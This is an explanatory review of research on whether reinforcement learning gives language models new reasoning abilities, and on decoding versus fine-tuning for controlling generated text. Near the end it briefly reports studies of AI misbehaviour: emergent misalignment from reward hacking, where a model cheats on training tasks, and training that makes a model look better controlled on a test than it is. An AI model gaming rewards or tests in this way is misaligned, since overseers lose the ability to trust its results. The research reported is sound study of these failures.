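One objection is that the base model may be guessing. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would solve 23% of the problems within 256 attempts and 64% within 1,024. Real models don't guess every number equally often, but a model that gives more varied answers has more chances to hit the right number by luck.

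To check whether correct answers were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read solutions to problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME 2024, it had one for five of six, leaving out an ambiguous case. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, because a program has to pass every unit test. The possibility of guessing therefore doesn't overturn the general finding, but six problems are too few to show how much guessing adds to the AIME scores.

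Their other main argument uses perplexity, which is higher when the base model assigns a text a lower probability per token. On two AIME problems, the trained model's solutions had about the same perplexity as the more probable of the base model's own solutions. They conclude that the base model could already produce those lines of reasoning.

But perplexity is an average, so it can be low even when a few tokens are improbable. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens, and the base model gives 960 of them a probability of 0.95 and the other 40 a probability of 0.2. The perplexity is 1.12, close to the minimum of 1, but the chance of sampling all 40 improbable tokens is 0.2⁴⁰, or about 10⁻²⁸. Many of those tokens may not matter, since a solution can usually be worded in several ways. If even ten of them do, the base model gets all ten right about once in ten million attempts.

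### Training for longer

Another objection is that the models were not trained for long enough. Yue and colleagues leave open whether much larger training runs would overtake the base model. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), standard runs stall after a few hundred steps because the penalty for moving away from the original model grows until it outweighs the reward.

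Researchers at NVIDIA designed ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) to get past this point. The method periodically replaces the reference model in the penalty with a recent copy of the model being trained and clears the optimiser's memory of past updates. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), which uses the same kind of reset, shows why training for longer is not enough on its own. When the researchers extended their first run without a reset, its score on programming problems dropped sharply.

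The formula for the tilted distribution shows what the resets do. With a penalty of strength β, the ideal result of the first round is proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y)/β). If the next round starts from that result and uses it as the new reference, the ideal result gains another factor of exp(r(y)/β). After m rounds, it is proportional to

p(y) × exp(m × r(y)/β)

which is what a single round with a penalty of β/m would give. To make a one-in-a-billion answer as likely as one that started near certainty, its reward must be higher by 20.7 × β with one round, but only by about 2.1 × β with ten. Even so, the formula only reweights the original probabilities. In this idealised picture, all reinforcement learning is reweighting, so the practical question is how rare an output can be before training.

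According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026), the central claim for ProRL is that after long training a model can solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. NVIDIA reports that a later version, ProRL v2, kept raising both pass@1 and pass@k on mathematics, programming and logic puzzles. The gains in pass@k matter most because pass@k declined in Yue and colleagues' experiments. The trained model's text also shared fewer word sequences with the pretraining data, but this is weaker evidence, since a model can describe an old method in new words.

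Longer training has limits too. NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that ProRL's gains shrank after thousands of steps, and that performance then stalled or got worse.

### A few tokens in each solution

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examined what training changed in the model's text, which a count of solved problems does not show. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They then intervened in the base model's decoding to see how much of the improvement they could reproduce without changing its weights. They tested on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with up to 8,192 tokens per answer.

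| Method | Single-answer accuracy |
|---|---|
| Base model, sampling at temperature 0.6 | 10.00% |
| Base model, greedy decoding | 11.7% |
| Base model, power sampling | 10.9% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.23% |
| The same, with the base model's own top token wherever the two models disagree | 14.74% |
| Base model, with the trained model's top token wherever the two disagree | 18.44% |
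| Trained model | 19.32% |

Power sampling, which favours texts with high overall probability under the base model, did no better than greedy decoding. It also raised the share of answers that never reached a final result from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. The larger Qwen3-8B did slightly worse with power sampling than with greedy decoding on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

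On the easier MATH500 problems, power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 points for three base models, or 18% to 27% of what reinforcement learning added. Karan and Du found much larger gains, probably in part because they compared power sampling with sampling at a temperature of 1 rather than 0.6.

The most successful intervention, token replacement, works as follows:

1. Both models read the text so far and compute their next-token probabilities.
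2. If they have the same most likely token, the program samples the next token from the base model.
3. If their most likely tokens differ, the program uses the trained model's.

Using the trained model's token at about 4% of positions recovered 90.5% of the gain from training, with a margin of error from 77% to 109%. On MATH500, the same method recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including one from the Llama family.

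The first replacement was always "Alright". The trained model begins its solutions with "Alright, I have this problem", while the base model often starts calculating at once. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" and letting it write the rest recovered 35% of the gain. This figure is rough, because the base model's own score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% across runs, and forcing "Alright, I" gave a score of only 11.61%. The later replacements added another 5.2 points, more than the first.

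Replacing a small share of the base model's tokens can have a large effect because the base model continues from each replacement. With token replacement, solutions averaged 6,217 tokens, about as long as the trained model's and nearly twice as long as the base model's. The base model still wrote 96% of this text, but the trained model's tokens repeatedly changed the direction of the solution.

### Why decoding cannot simply find those tokens

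Four per cent of 6,217 tokens is about 250 replacements per solution, and all of them came from a model that had already been through training. The program ran that model at every step to find where it disagreed with the base model and to choose the replacements. Token replacement therefore depends on a second model, as proxy-tuning does. It shows where training helps, but it does not show that the base model could have found those tokens alone.

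The base model's uncertainty can be used to find the positions where the choice of token matters, but not to identify the right token. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict where the two models' probabilities would differ most, using mainly the base model's confidence. It ranked a position with a large difference above another position about 97% of the time. But when they applied power sampling only at the positions it picked out, accuracy was 9.84%, no better than with ordinary sampling.

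Simple rules did not supply the right token either. The trained model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per solution, often before checking its work, while the base model writes it 0.3 times. Zhang and colleagues tried inserting "Wait" whenever the base model began a new heading straight after a formula. Accuracy fell to 4.48%, because the rule interrupted the model whether or not there was anything to check. In the successful solutions they examined, words such as "Wait" and "Alright" made up only about 2% of the replacements, and around three quarters were ordinary changes of wording.

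A blind search would be hopeless, because even two candidates at each of 250 positions give about 10⁷⁵ combinations. Many of the changes are only paraphrases, so a search wouldn't need to find one exact combination, but it would need a way to tell which changes matter. A scorer that judges unfinished solutions might provide this. The experiments don't rule this out, because they tested only power sampling, greedy choices and fixed rules.

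The results with more samples show which premise of the argument for decoding does not hold here. The table gives the share of the 120 problems that each method solved at least once.

| Samples per problem | 1 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 52.5% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 57.1% | 61.4% |
| Token replacement | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 61.0% | 67.5% |

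The base model got the correct final answer to 61.6% of the problems at least once in 256 samples, three times the trained model's single-answer accuracy. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, but the base model seems able to solve many of the problems. Decoding falls short mainly because the base model's probabilities do not show which answers are correct. Training used a checker that had the right answers to the training problems, and the trained model can apply what it learned to new problems without a checker.

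Token replacement also complicates the finding that training narrows what a model can solve. At 256 samples, the trained model had lost its lead over the base model, as Yue and colleagues would predict. But replacing some of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices solved 6.1 percentage points more problems than the trained model alone, with a margin of error from 0.8 to 11.0. Its 5.9-point lead over the base model could be due to chance. Drawing 92% of complete answers from the trained model and the rest from the base model gave 61.45%, so pooling the two models' answers does not explain the gain. Token replacement also kept more of the base model's variety than training did. In 16 solutions to the same problem, it produced an average of 9.7 different openings, compared with 3.2 for the trained model and 15.6 for the base model.

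Training can teach a model useful choices while reducing the variety of its outputs. A low pass@k for the trained model may reflect this lost variety, so it does not prove that the choices were worthless. Zhang and colleagues also do not claim that training created reasoning the base model could never have produced.

### Combining known skills

AIME problems are a poor test of whether a model has learned a new skill, because nobody knows exactly what its pretraining data contained. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, avoided this uncertainty by inventing a task. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. One function removes repeated neighbouring letters and another reverses the string, so applying them in turn changes "hello" to "helo" and then to "oleh".

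They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in two stages. In the first, the model solved problems that each used one function, whose definition was in the prompt. They kept the correct solutions, deleted the definitions from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on the result to teach it what each function name meant. The prompts in the second stage gave only the names. In the main version, they trained the model on pairs of nested functions with reinforcement learning, and the reward depended only on the final string. The tests used functions that the second stage had left out.

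| Second stage of training | Two nested functions | Three nested functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near 0% |
| Imitation of the model's own correct solutions to pairs | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |

The model trained on pairs also improved from 1% to 15% on problems with four nested functions, although it had never trained on more than two. Before the second stage, more than half of its answers to problems with three functions ignored the nesting. Afterwards none did, and most errors came from misapplying a single function.

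On problems with five nested functions, drawing more samples widened the trained model's lead over the starting model, from 4 points with one sample to about 25 points with 1,024. On problems with one or two functions, the lead shrank as the number of samples grew, as it did in the mathematics experiments. Yuan and colleagues suggest that earlier researchers saw no new abilities because they trained and tested on problems that base models could often solve already, so a model could do well in training without learning anything new.

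The skill of combining functions also transferred to Countdown, a task in which a player has to reach a target number by doing arithmetic with a given set of numbers. Reinforcement learning on nested string functions, without Countdown puzzles, raised accuracy on three-number puzzles from about 17% to 35%, but only if the model had already learned the basic Countdown skills by imitation. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown directly and found that the models could solve longer puzzles and write expressions with structures they had not seen in training. The models had more trouble with deeply nested expressions than with ones that split the calculation evenly.

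### New procedures from small steps

Abdulsalam and colleagues also controlled the pretraining. They trained a small model from scratch on an invented system of rules for rewriting strings of symbols, so they knew every rule it had seen and could check every step it wrote. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reducing a long string to a single symbol. They limited answers to 256 tokens, which was too few to solve the harder problems by applying one rule at a time.

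The starting model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 samples each. After reinforcement learning, the model solved problems at both levels within 16 samples. It had learned valid shortcuts that merged several rules into one step, and it used the same shortcuts on different problems. This happened only if simplifying steps had often followed one another in the pretraining data, and not if the same number of these steps were scattered among others.

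They found something similar when Qwen3-4B simplified logic circuits after brief fine-tuning on single steps. At four difficulty levels with 40 problems each, the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 problems within 16 samples. The starting model rarely solved any of them within 1,024 samples. The trained model also used a shortcut that no training problem had required, and applied it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

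The length limit makes this result weaker evidence that decoding cannot match training. The starting model solved 39 of the 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution fitted within the limit. Training gave the model a shorter method, which is valuable, but with a higher limit the starting model might have solved many of the harder circuits step by step.

It does help to explain why reinforcement learning beat imitation of the model's own successes, both here and in Yuan and colleagues' tests. Imitation copies everything in a successful solution, including its mistakes, while GRPO also learns from failed solutions. Suppose two of eight solutions are correct, which gives each correct one a score of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If a faulty step appears in one correct solution and five wrong ones, its total is 0.75 − 1.25 = −0.5, so GRPO makes the step less likely, whereas imitation would have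 made it more likely.

This comparison also shows that training stores good shortcuts in the model's weights, which most decoding methods in this field do not do. When best-of-N finds a shortcut on one problem, it has to find it again on the next.

### When complete solutions never turn up

Other studies have found that reinforcement learning on separate skills fails to teach models to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) trained models on individual mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill, but they almost always failed when a problem needed two together. This fits the results for string functions, where practice on single functions did not teach models to nest them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that practice on separate skills does not reliably carry over to combined tasks, although practice on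 combined tasks also improves the separate skills.

Training on combined problems can greatly improve a model's accuracy on longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) chained pairs of mathematics problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. After training on these pairs, a 4B model solved 69% of chains of three, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a 30B model, the figures were 78% and 58%.

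Even training on combined problems does not always work. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped only if the model had first seen worked examples of two-part chains. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, likewise conclude that supervised examples teach a model to combine skills, and that reinforcement learning preserves this ability without extending it to longer combinations.

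Qu's experiments offer an explanation. They used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G changes 81234 to 12348 and then to 42348. Each problem asked for two to four operations and included both F and G, and a program checked every step. Qu gave three small models different supervised training, then put all of them through the same 150 updates of GRPO. The table shows single-answer accuracy on new problems before and after GRPO. The accuracies after GRPO are averages over three runs.

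| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 100 combined examples | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
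| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

After learning two operations, F and G, separately, all three models performed each one almost perfectly, but none solved any test problem that combined them in 64 attempts. GRPO then had no effect on the two Qwen models, because it gets no training signal from a group of answers that all fail. A hundred combined examples were enough to produce occasional successes, and GRPO then raised accuracy by 27 to 39 percentage points.

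Gemma improved without any combined examples, although it too had failed every test problem. Qu found that Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each. That is roughly one success in 20,000 samples, which may have been enough to get GRPO started. A model that scores zero on a test can therefore still have rare successes that are useful for training.

The models that had learned F and then seen 300 combined examples almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, but they sometimes used it correctly within a longer solution. GRPO made those solutions much more common. Whether a model ever produced complete solutions predicted the effect of training better than testing its skills separately did.

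This helps reconcile the other findings. Yuan and colleagues' starting model could already solve some pairs of functions, so reinforcement learning had successes to reward, and the skill then extended to deeper nesting. In *Select and Improve*, the model without worked examples had to start with chains of at least three parts and may never have finished one. Reinforcement learning seems able to teach composition, but it usually needs a few complete successes to begin with. In Qu's experiments, it also raised pass@64 when those successes were rare, from 53% to 97% for Qwen2.5 with F, G and 300 combined examples.

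Sampling whole answers also depends on those rare successes, so it would fail on the same problems as GRPO. A decoding method that works step by step might do better. Qu's models could perform F and G almost perfectly when asked for one at a time, so a short program could read the list of operations, call the model once for each and pass the result along. This would probably solve nearly every problem without further training. But the program would be composing the operations, and it could do so only because each problem lists them in order, which a hard mathematics problem does not.

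### Knowledge the model lacks

The evidence against decoding is clearest when the model lacks a piece of knowledge. Before the first stage of Yuan and colleagues' training, nothing in the model connected the name func_16 with removing repeated letters. Fine-tuning by imitation taught it that connection, which no method of choosing among its outputs could have established without a checker or some other outside source.

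Reinforcement learning also struggles with missing knowledge. Qu's models that had learned only F stayed at zero after GRPO. When Yuan and colleagues left out the basic Countdown skills, practice on nested string functions did not help with Countdown at all. Models also failed when a problem needed a new idea. In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), models wrote programs to simulate bouncing objects. After reinforcement learning, they solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined familiar features in new ways, such as a moving box with gravity, but stayed near zero on problems with unfamiliar kinds of motion, such as perfectly repeating paths. *OMEGA* reports similar failures on mathematics problems that need a new strategy. These results come from particular models and training runs and do not set a limit on what larger ones can discover.

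Imitating a stronger model can fill such gaps. Yue and colleagues tested a 7B model trained on worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. It solved clearly more problems than its base model at every number of samples, whereas the version trained by reinforcement learning lost its lead as the number of samples grew. The worked solutions introduced methods from outside the base model, which neither sampling from that model nor rewarding its own answers can do directly.

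However, a model that lacks knowledge doesn't always need training. Yuan and colleagues produced their first-stage examples by putting each function's definition in the prompt, and the model could often work out the right string from it before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then let the model do this without the definition. A developer who can put the definition in every prompt may not need to change the weights, but a better decoder could not have supplied that information.

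## Decoding and fine-tuning compared for control

A model that can write polite replies may still occasionally write a rude one. Preventing this requires control, not new abilities. Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation for Large Language Models*, divide controllability into two demands: the text must meet a stated condition, and it must stay fluent, helpful and varied while doing so. Without the second demand, a model could be safe by replying "I can't answer" to everything, which would make it useless.

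In practice, four more things matter:

- how easily a user can change a requirement, or its strength, from one request to the next
- how well a method handles several requirements at once
- what else the method changes, such as the model's general knowledge
- whether the control persists when someone copies the weights or runs them with other software

No method does best on all six.

### Prompting against guided decoding

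Many guided decoding methods date from the time of GPT-2, which did not reliably follow instructions. Ashok and Póczos (2024), in *Controllable Text Generation in the Instruction-Tuning Era*, asked whether these methods still help with models that developers have fine-tuned to follow instructions. They compared nine ways of continuing a text in a required style:

- One of the researchers wrote the continuation by hand.
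- Greedy decoding ignored the requirement.
- Reranking generated several texts by beam search and kept the one that a classifier rated highest.
- A zero-shot prompt simply asked for the style, for example "Make the output exciting".
- A few-shot prompt added two worked examples.
- The other four were FUDGE, the lookahead version of NeuroLogic, DExperts, and Air, a variant of DExperts meant to stay stable when the steering is strong.

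Each method continued 50 openings per task, or 20 for the topic task. Three paid raters scored every text from 1 to 10 on fluency and on how well it met the requirement. The table shows the average scores for meeting the requirement. Scores marked with an asterisk come from the base version of Mistral, and the rest come from Mistral-7B-Instruct.

| Method | Non-toxic | Positive | World news | Sensational | Exciting |
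|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writer | 7.92 | 8.04 | 7.84 | 7.24 | 7.44 |
| Greedy decoding | 6.48* | 7.26* | 6.79 | 7.08 | 6.76 |
| Reranking | 6.56 | 7.67 | 7.16 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| Zero-shot prompt | 7.86 | 8.11 | 7.89 | 7.20 | 7.53 |
| Few-shot prompt | 7.72 | 7.69 | 7.72 | 7.04 | 7.55 |
| FUDGE | 7.35 | 7.49 | 7.14 | 7.18 | 6.97 |
| NeuroLogic | 7.48 | 7.53 | 7.21 | 6.93 | 7.03 |
| DExperts | 7.22* | 7.39* | 7.20 | 6.91 | 6.84 |
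| Air | 6.57* | 7.02* | 6.97 | 6.49 | 6.72 |

The zero-shot prompt beat every decoding method on all five tasks, and the human writer on three. The prompt's texts were also slightly more fluent than those from the four guided methods. On a sixth task, writing an ironic two-sentence story, the human writer scored 7.91, the zero-shot prompt 7.65 and reranking 7.12. FUDGE and NeuroLogic have no scores for this task because they were too slow. FUDGE took 14 hours to write five stories, and NeuroLogic had not finished one after 24 hours.

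On five of the tasks, the best prompt led the best decoding method by a small margin: 0.02 points on sensationalism, 0.38 on toxicity, 0.44 on positive tone, 0.52 on excitement and 0.68 on world news. Ashok and Póczos report an average standard deviation for each task, which ranges from 0.33 to 0.51 on these five. Only the leads on excitement and world news are larger than the standard deviation for their task.

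A standard deviation measures the spread of scores, and an average is more precise than a single score. If the 0.43 for toxicity is the spread between texts, the standard error of an average over 50 texts is about 0.06, and a lead of 0.38 is very unlikely to be chance. If the 0.43 is the spread between the three raters, the standard error is about 0.25, and the lead could be chance. The consistent direction of the results is therefore stronger evidence than any single gap, and sensationalism is best treated as a tie.

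The decoding methods might also do better with more careful tuning. One researcher chose their settings by judging five sample texts per setting, all on the positive-tone task. Reranking, FUDGE and NeuroLogic also relied on a classifier trained on labels from GPT-3.5, so its mistakes affected their output. However, nobody tuned the prompts at all. The benchmark reports no results for prompting and guided decoding combined, although Mousavi and Termehchy found that the combination worked much better than either alone on CommonGen.

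### Where prompting fails

Prompting did much worse on rules about structure. Ashok and Póczos asked for continuations with a certain number of words, sentences or parts of speech, and checked the results with software. The table shows success rates averaged over five sets of openings.

| Requirement | Zero-shot prompt | NeuroLogic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 words | 75% | 20% |
| Exactly 5 words | 20% | 9% |
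| Exactly 10 words | 11% | 14% |
| Exactly 1 sentence | 95% | 45% |
| Exactly 2 sentences | 89% | 94% |
| Exactly 3 sentences | 85% | 95% |
| Exactly 1 noun | 0% | 0% |
| Exactly 2 verbs | 0% | 0% |

People find these tasks easy. NeuroLogic did no better overall. A mask could guarantee the word counts, because a program can count words and allow the end marker only after the fifth word, but the sentence might then stop in an awkward place. Requirements about nouns and verbs are harder to enforce with a mask, since the part of speech of a word such as "run" can depend on later words.

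### What prompting owes to fine-tuning

Prompting changes no weights, but it works this well only because developers had already fine-tuned the model. This benchmark used prompts only with instruction-tuned models. FUDGE, by contrast, gained nothing from instruction tuning. On the toxicity task it scored 7.38 with the base version of Mistral and 7.35 with the tuned one. In this benchmark, therefore, fine-tuning followed by a prompt beat guided decoding, which is evidence for fine-tuning as a source of control.

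In *Controlled Text Generation with Natural Language Instructions*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2023) trained this ability directly. They took ordinary sentences from the web and used software to identify requirements each sentence met, such as containing certain keywords or having a certain length. They put these requirements into words, placed them before the sentence, and fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter model on millions of these pairs. The model, InstructCTG, needs no special decoding.

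One version was fine-tuned without any length requirements but still met 82% of such requirements, compared with 65% for the original model, which already had general instruction tuning. Adding five examples to the prompt raised the fine-tuned version's rate to 88%. Fine-tuning had improved the model's ability to follow requirements in general, including a kind it was not trained on.

### Newer comparisons

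Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, largely agrees with Ashok and Póczos. Sun's main test was TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. Another model judged whether each answer was both true and informative. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 61.1% with greedy decoding.

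One of the methods, DoLa, compares the predictions of a model's early and late layers and favours tokens that gain probability in the later ones. Its developers had reported gains of 12 to 17 points on older LLaMA models. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the best of seven DoLa settings scored one point below greedy decoding, and no learned or previously published method that Sun tested beat changing the temperature. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning raised the score by 12 points on 200 of the questions.

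Sun's scores also depend heavily on the judge. When the model criticised and rewrote its own answers, its score rose by 3.1 points with the original judge, Llama-3.3-70B, but fell by 3.9 points when GPT-6 Astra judged the same texts. The judges disagreed mostly about long rewrites, which had twice the token limit of the first answers. Nobody could rejudge the step-by-step answers because the texts had not been kept, so the 12-point gain is based on one judge's scores.

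Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, found a much better result for guided decoding. They ran 12 systems on the same openings. For sentiment and topic, they averaged the verdicts of three classifiers, because the ranking can depend on which classifier is used. The table shows how often seven of the systems met the requirement.

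| System | How it controls the text | Sentiment | Topic | All keywords included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior CTG | Fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium | 92.6% | 84.3% | – |
| C-BART | BART fine-tuned to use keywords | – | – | 100% |
| GeDi | GPT-2 XL steered by a tuned model | 91.2% | 84.0% | – |
| PPLM | GPT-2 Medium steered by a classifier | 73.8% | 72.1% | – |
| BOLT | GPT-2 Large with adjustable biases on its scores | 63.6% | – | 26.7% |
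| DExperts | GPT-2 Large steered by two tuned models | 50.4% | – | – |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | Zero-shot prompt | 90.7% | 55.6% | 27.6% |

In topic control, GeDi and the small fine-tuned model both beat a far larger prompted model by more than 28 points. In sentiment control, the three scored nearly the same. When the text had to include given keywords, a model fine-tuned for exactly that task succeeded every time, while the prompted model and the decoding method each left out at least one keyword in almost three quarters of their texts.

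Prompting came first in Ashok and Póczos's topic test. The choice of judge may explain the difference. The three topic classifiers were all trained on the same collection of news articles, so they may have counted a text as being about business only if it resembled a business news story, whereas human raters could accept any text on the subject. The DExperts score of 50.4% is also hard to interpret. It is about what chance would give with two possible sentiments, yet the method's developers had reported real control. Lorandi and Belz found that most systems did worse than their original papers reported, but a score this close to chance could also mean that something went wrong when they ran the method.

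The prompted models in these comparisons are old. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so its failures on topic and keywords are weak evidence of how well current models follow instructions. Most of the specialised systems are even older, and the comparison shows that narrow fine-tuning could already make a small model very reliable at one task.

### Side effects

*Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models* (Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2024) compares decoding and fine-tuning as ways to avoid toxic text. The decoding method, NADO, works much like FUDGE, with a small auxiliary model as the classifier.

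They compared NADO with reinforcement learning and with a fine-tuning method of their own, which uses NADO as a teacher. It minimises

ordinary training loss + λ × KL(model ‖ model guided by NADO)

where λ sets the strength of the control. The second term moves the weights towards the probabilities that guided decoding would give. On general text, the training replaces it with the KL divergence from the original model, which protects what the model already knew. NADO and the model train side by side, so the teacher keeps up with the model it steers.

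The table shows the share of toxic texts and the scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in many subjects) and a set of commonsense questions.

| Model | Method | Toxic texts | MMLU | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | No control | 23.0% | 35.1% | 75.6% |
| | Fine-tuning on filtered data | 21.9% | 34.6% | 75.1% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 15.2% | 33.6% | 73.2% |
| | NADO decoding | 16.8% | 31.1% | 71.4% |
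| | Fine-tuning with NADO as teacher | 14.2% | 33.9% | 73.6% |
| Falcon-7B | No control | 14.0% | 27.2% | 76.1% |
| | Fine-tuning on filtered data | 13.6% | 26.4% | 74.9% |
| | Reinforcement learning | 9.8% | 25.4% | 74.4% |
| | NADO decoding | 7.3% | 23.6% | 72.5% |
| | Fine-tuning with NADO as teacher | 7.3% | 26.1% | 74.5% |

Every method lowered the other scores, and NADO decoding lowered them most. Llama-7B's MMLU score fell by 4.0 points with NADO decoding, compared with 1.2 for fine-tuning with the same teacher. Falcon-7B's MMLU scores mean little, because guessing gives 25%, but the drops in its commonsense scores ranked the methods in the same order. These results go against the common argument that decoding better preserves a model's knowledge. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the advantages of methods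 that don't train the model.

Both can be right, because the damage from decoding lasts only while the control is on. Meng and colleagues left it on while the model answered exam questions, which have little to do with toxicity. A developer who can recognise such questions can switch the control off for them and recover the original scores. Fine-tuning does less damage here, but the damage affects every request.

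Decoding-time methods can also reduce text quality. Zhou and colleagues asked models to paraphrase a question using a given keyword. Adding NeuroLogic to a fine-tuned model lowered its score for overlap with human paraphrases from 51.7 to 48.5. InstructCTG scored 57.4 and used the keyword almost as often, in 96.1% of cases compared with 96.5% for NeuroLogic. InstructCTG puts the keyword in the prompt, so it can influence the whole sentence, whereas with NeuroLogic the model has to fit the keyword into a sentence it is writing without it.

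### Adjusting and combining requirements

Decoding is easiest to adjust when the user wants more or less of something that a scorer already measures. A program can change the strength of control or the number of samples for each request without retraining the model. But these settings don't always give precise control. Contrastive decoding, for example, boosts tokens that a stronger model favours more than a weaker one does. When Sun raised its strength from 0.1 to 2.0, the model became more cautious, and the share of informative answers fell from 76% to 42%. The share of true answers showed no clear trend.

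If no scorer exists for a requirement, stating the requirement in a prompt is easier than building one. Ashok and Póczos build a scorer from a one-line description by having the language model write texts, a second model label them, and a classifier learn from the labels. Their benchmark took up to 30,000 texts per task, whereas a prompt needs one sentence. Zhou and colleagues tested InstructCTG on political slant, which it had not seen in training. With a few examples in the prompt, InstructCTG met the requirement 83.4% of the time, compared with 80.5% for COLD, a decoding method whose classifier had trained on political slant.

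The drawback of prompts is that wording matters. Wang and colleagues point out in their survey of decoding methods that slight changes in a prompt's format can change results considerably, a problem that a fixed mask or scorer avoids.

Every method has more trouble meeting several requirements at once. If a model meets each of three independent requirements 90% of the time, it meets all three only 73% of the time. A mask that guarantees one of them raises this to 81%. Fine-tuning usually needs examples that meet all the requirements together, but decoding methods can do without them by combining separate scorers, as FUDGE did for couplets. When Lorandi and Belz asked for a certain sentiment and topic in the same text, Prior CTG lost much of the control it had shown over each one separately, and PPLM, a decoding method, did best. Zhou and colleagues trained InstructCTG for this case on another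 million examples that combined two to five requirements.

### How far trained behaviour carries over

A mask applies its rule to every text, however unusual the request, but fine-tuned behaviour may not extend beyond situations like those in training. For example, Meng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-7B on text with the toxic examples removed, and this barely reduced toxicity. They suggest that a model trained only on clean text can still respond badly to a toxic prompt because it has never seen one in training.

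Training on more kinds of requirement can help a fine-tuned model meet requirements outside the range it was trained on. Zhou and colleagues trained two models on texts of fewer than 60 words, then asked them for texts of 100 to 105 words. The model fine-tuned only on length requirements produced the right length 91% of the time, compared with 97% for InstructCTG, which was trained on many kinds of requirement.

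For broader values, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) gives encouraging evidence from experiments on older versions of Anthropic's Claude. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice and acting are different tasks. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test raised the test score but did not improve results on separate audits, so examples that closely match a test can make a model look better controlled than it is.

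The effects of training on documents do not always generalise. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that this training failed to protect models against emergent misalignment from reward hacking, in which a model learns to cheat on its training tasks and then misbehaves in unrelated ways.

Learned scorers have a similar weakness. Ashok and Póczos note that researchers have often trained sentiment classifiers on film reviews and then used them to steer chat or news text, where the classifiers may be less reliable. Only rules that a program can check exactly avoid this problem.

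### Persistence and access

Fine-tuned behaviour is stored in the weights, so it stays with them when someone copies the model or runs it with different software. A mask or scorer is part of the program that serves the model, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out. Decoding-time methods therefore give a company good control over its own service but almost none over an open model after release. However, a new owner can undo fine-tuned behaviour by fine-tuning the model again, and changes to decoding settings can weaken safeguards that training put in place.

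Customers of a closed model can use only the controls that the provider offers. Many decoding methods, including proxy-tuning, need token scores or internal states that commercial services often withhold, as Pan and colleagues note. Customers can still write prompts, pay for several answers and choose among them, and use a built-in mask such as OpenAI's for JSON. They can fine-tune the model only if the provider sells fine-tuning as a service.

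### Cost

Fine-tuning costs a lot once, while most decoding methods add a little to every answer. Suppose, purely for illustration, that fine-tuning costs $10,000 and an ordinary answer costs $0.01. Best-of-9 generates eight extra answers each time, which adds $0.08. The two cost the same after

$10,000 / $0.08 = 125,000 answers

Fine-tuning becomes cheaper overall after 25 days for a service that gives 5,000 answers a day. Decoding would cost $160 for a research project with 2,000 prompts.

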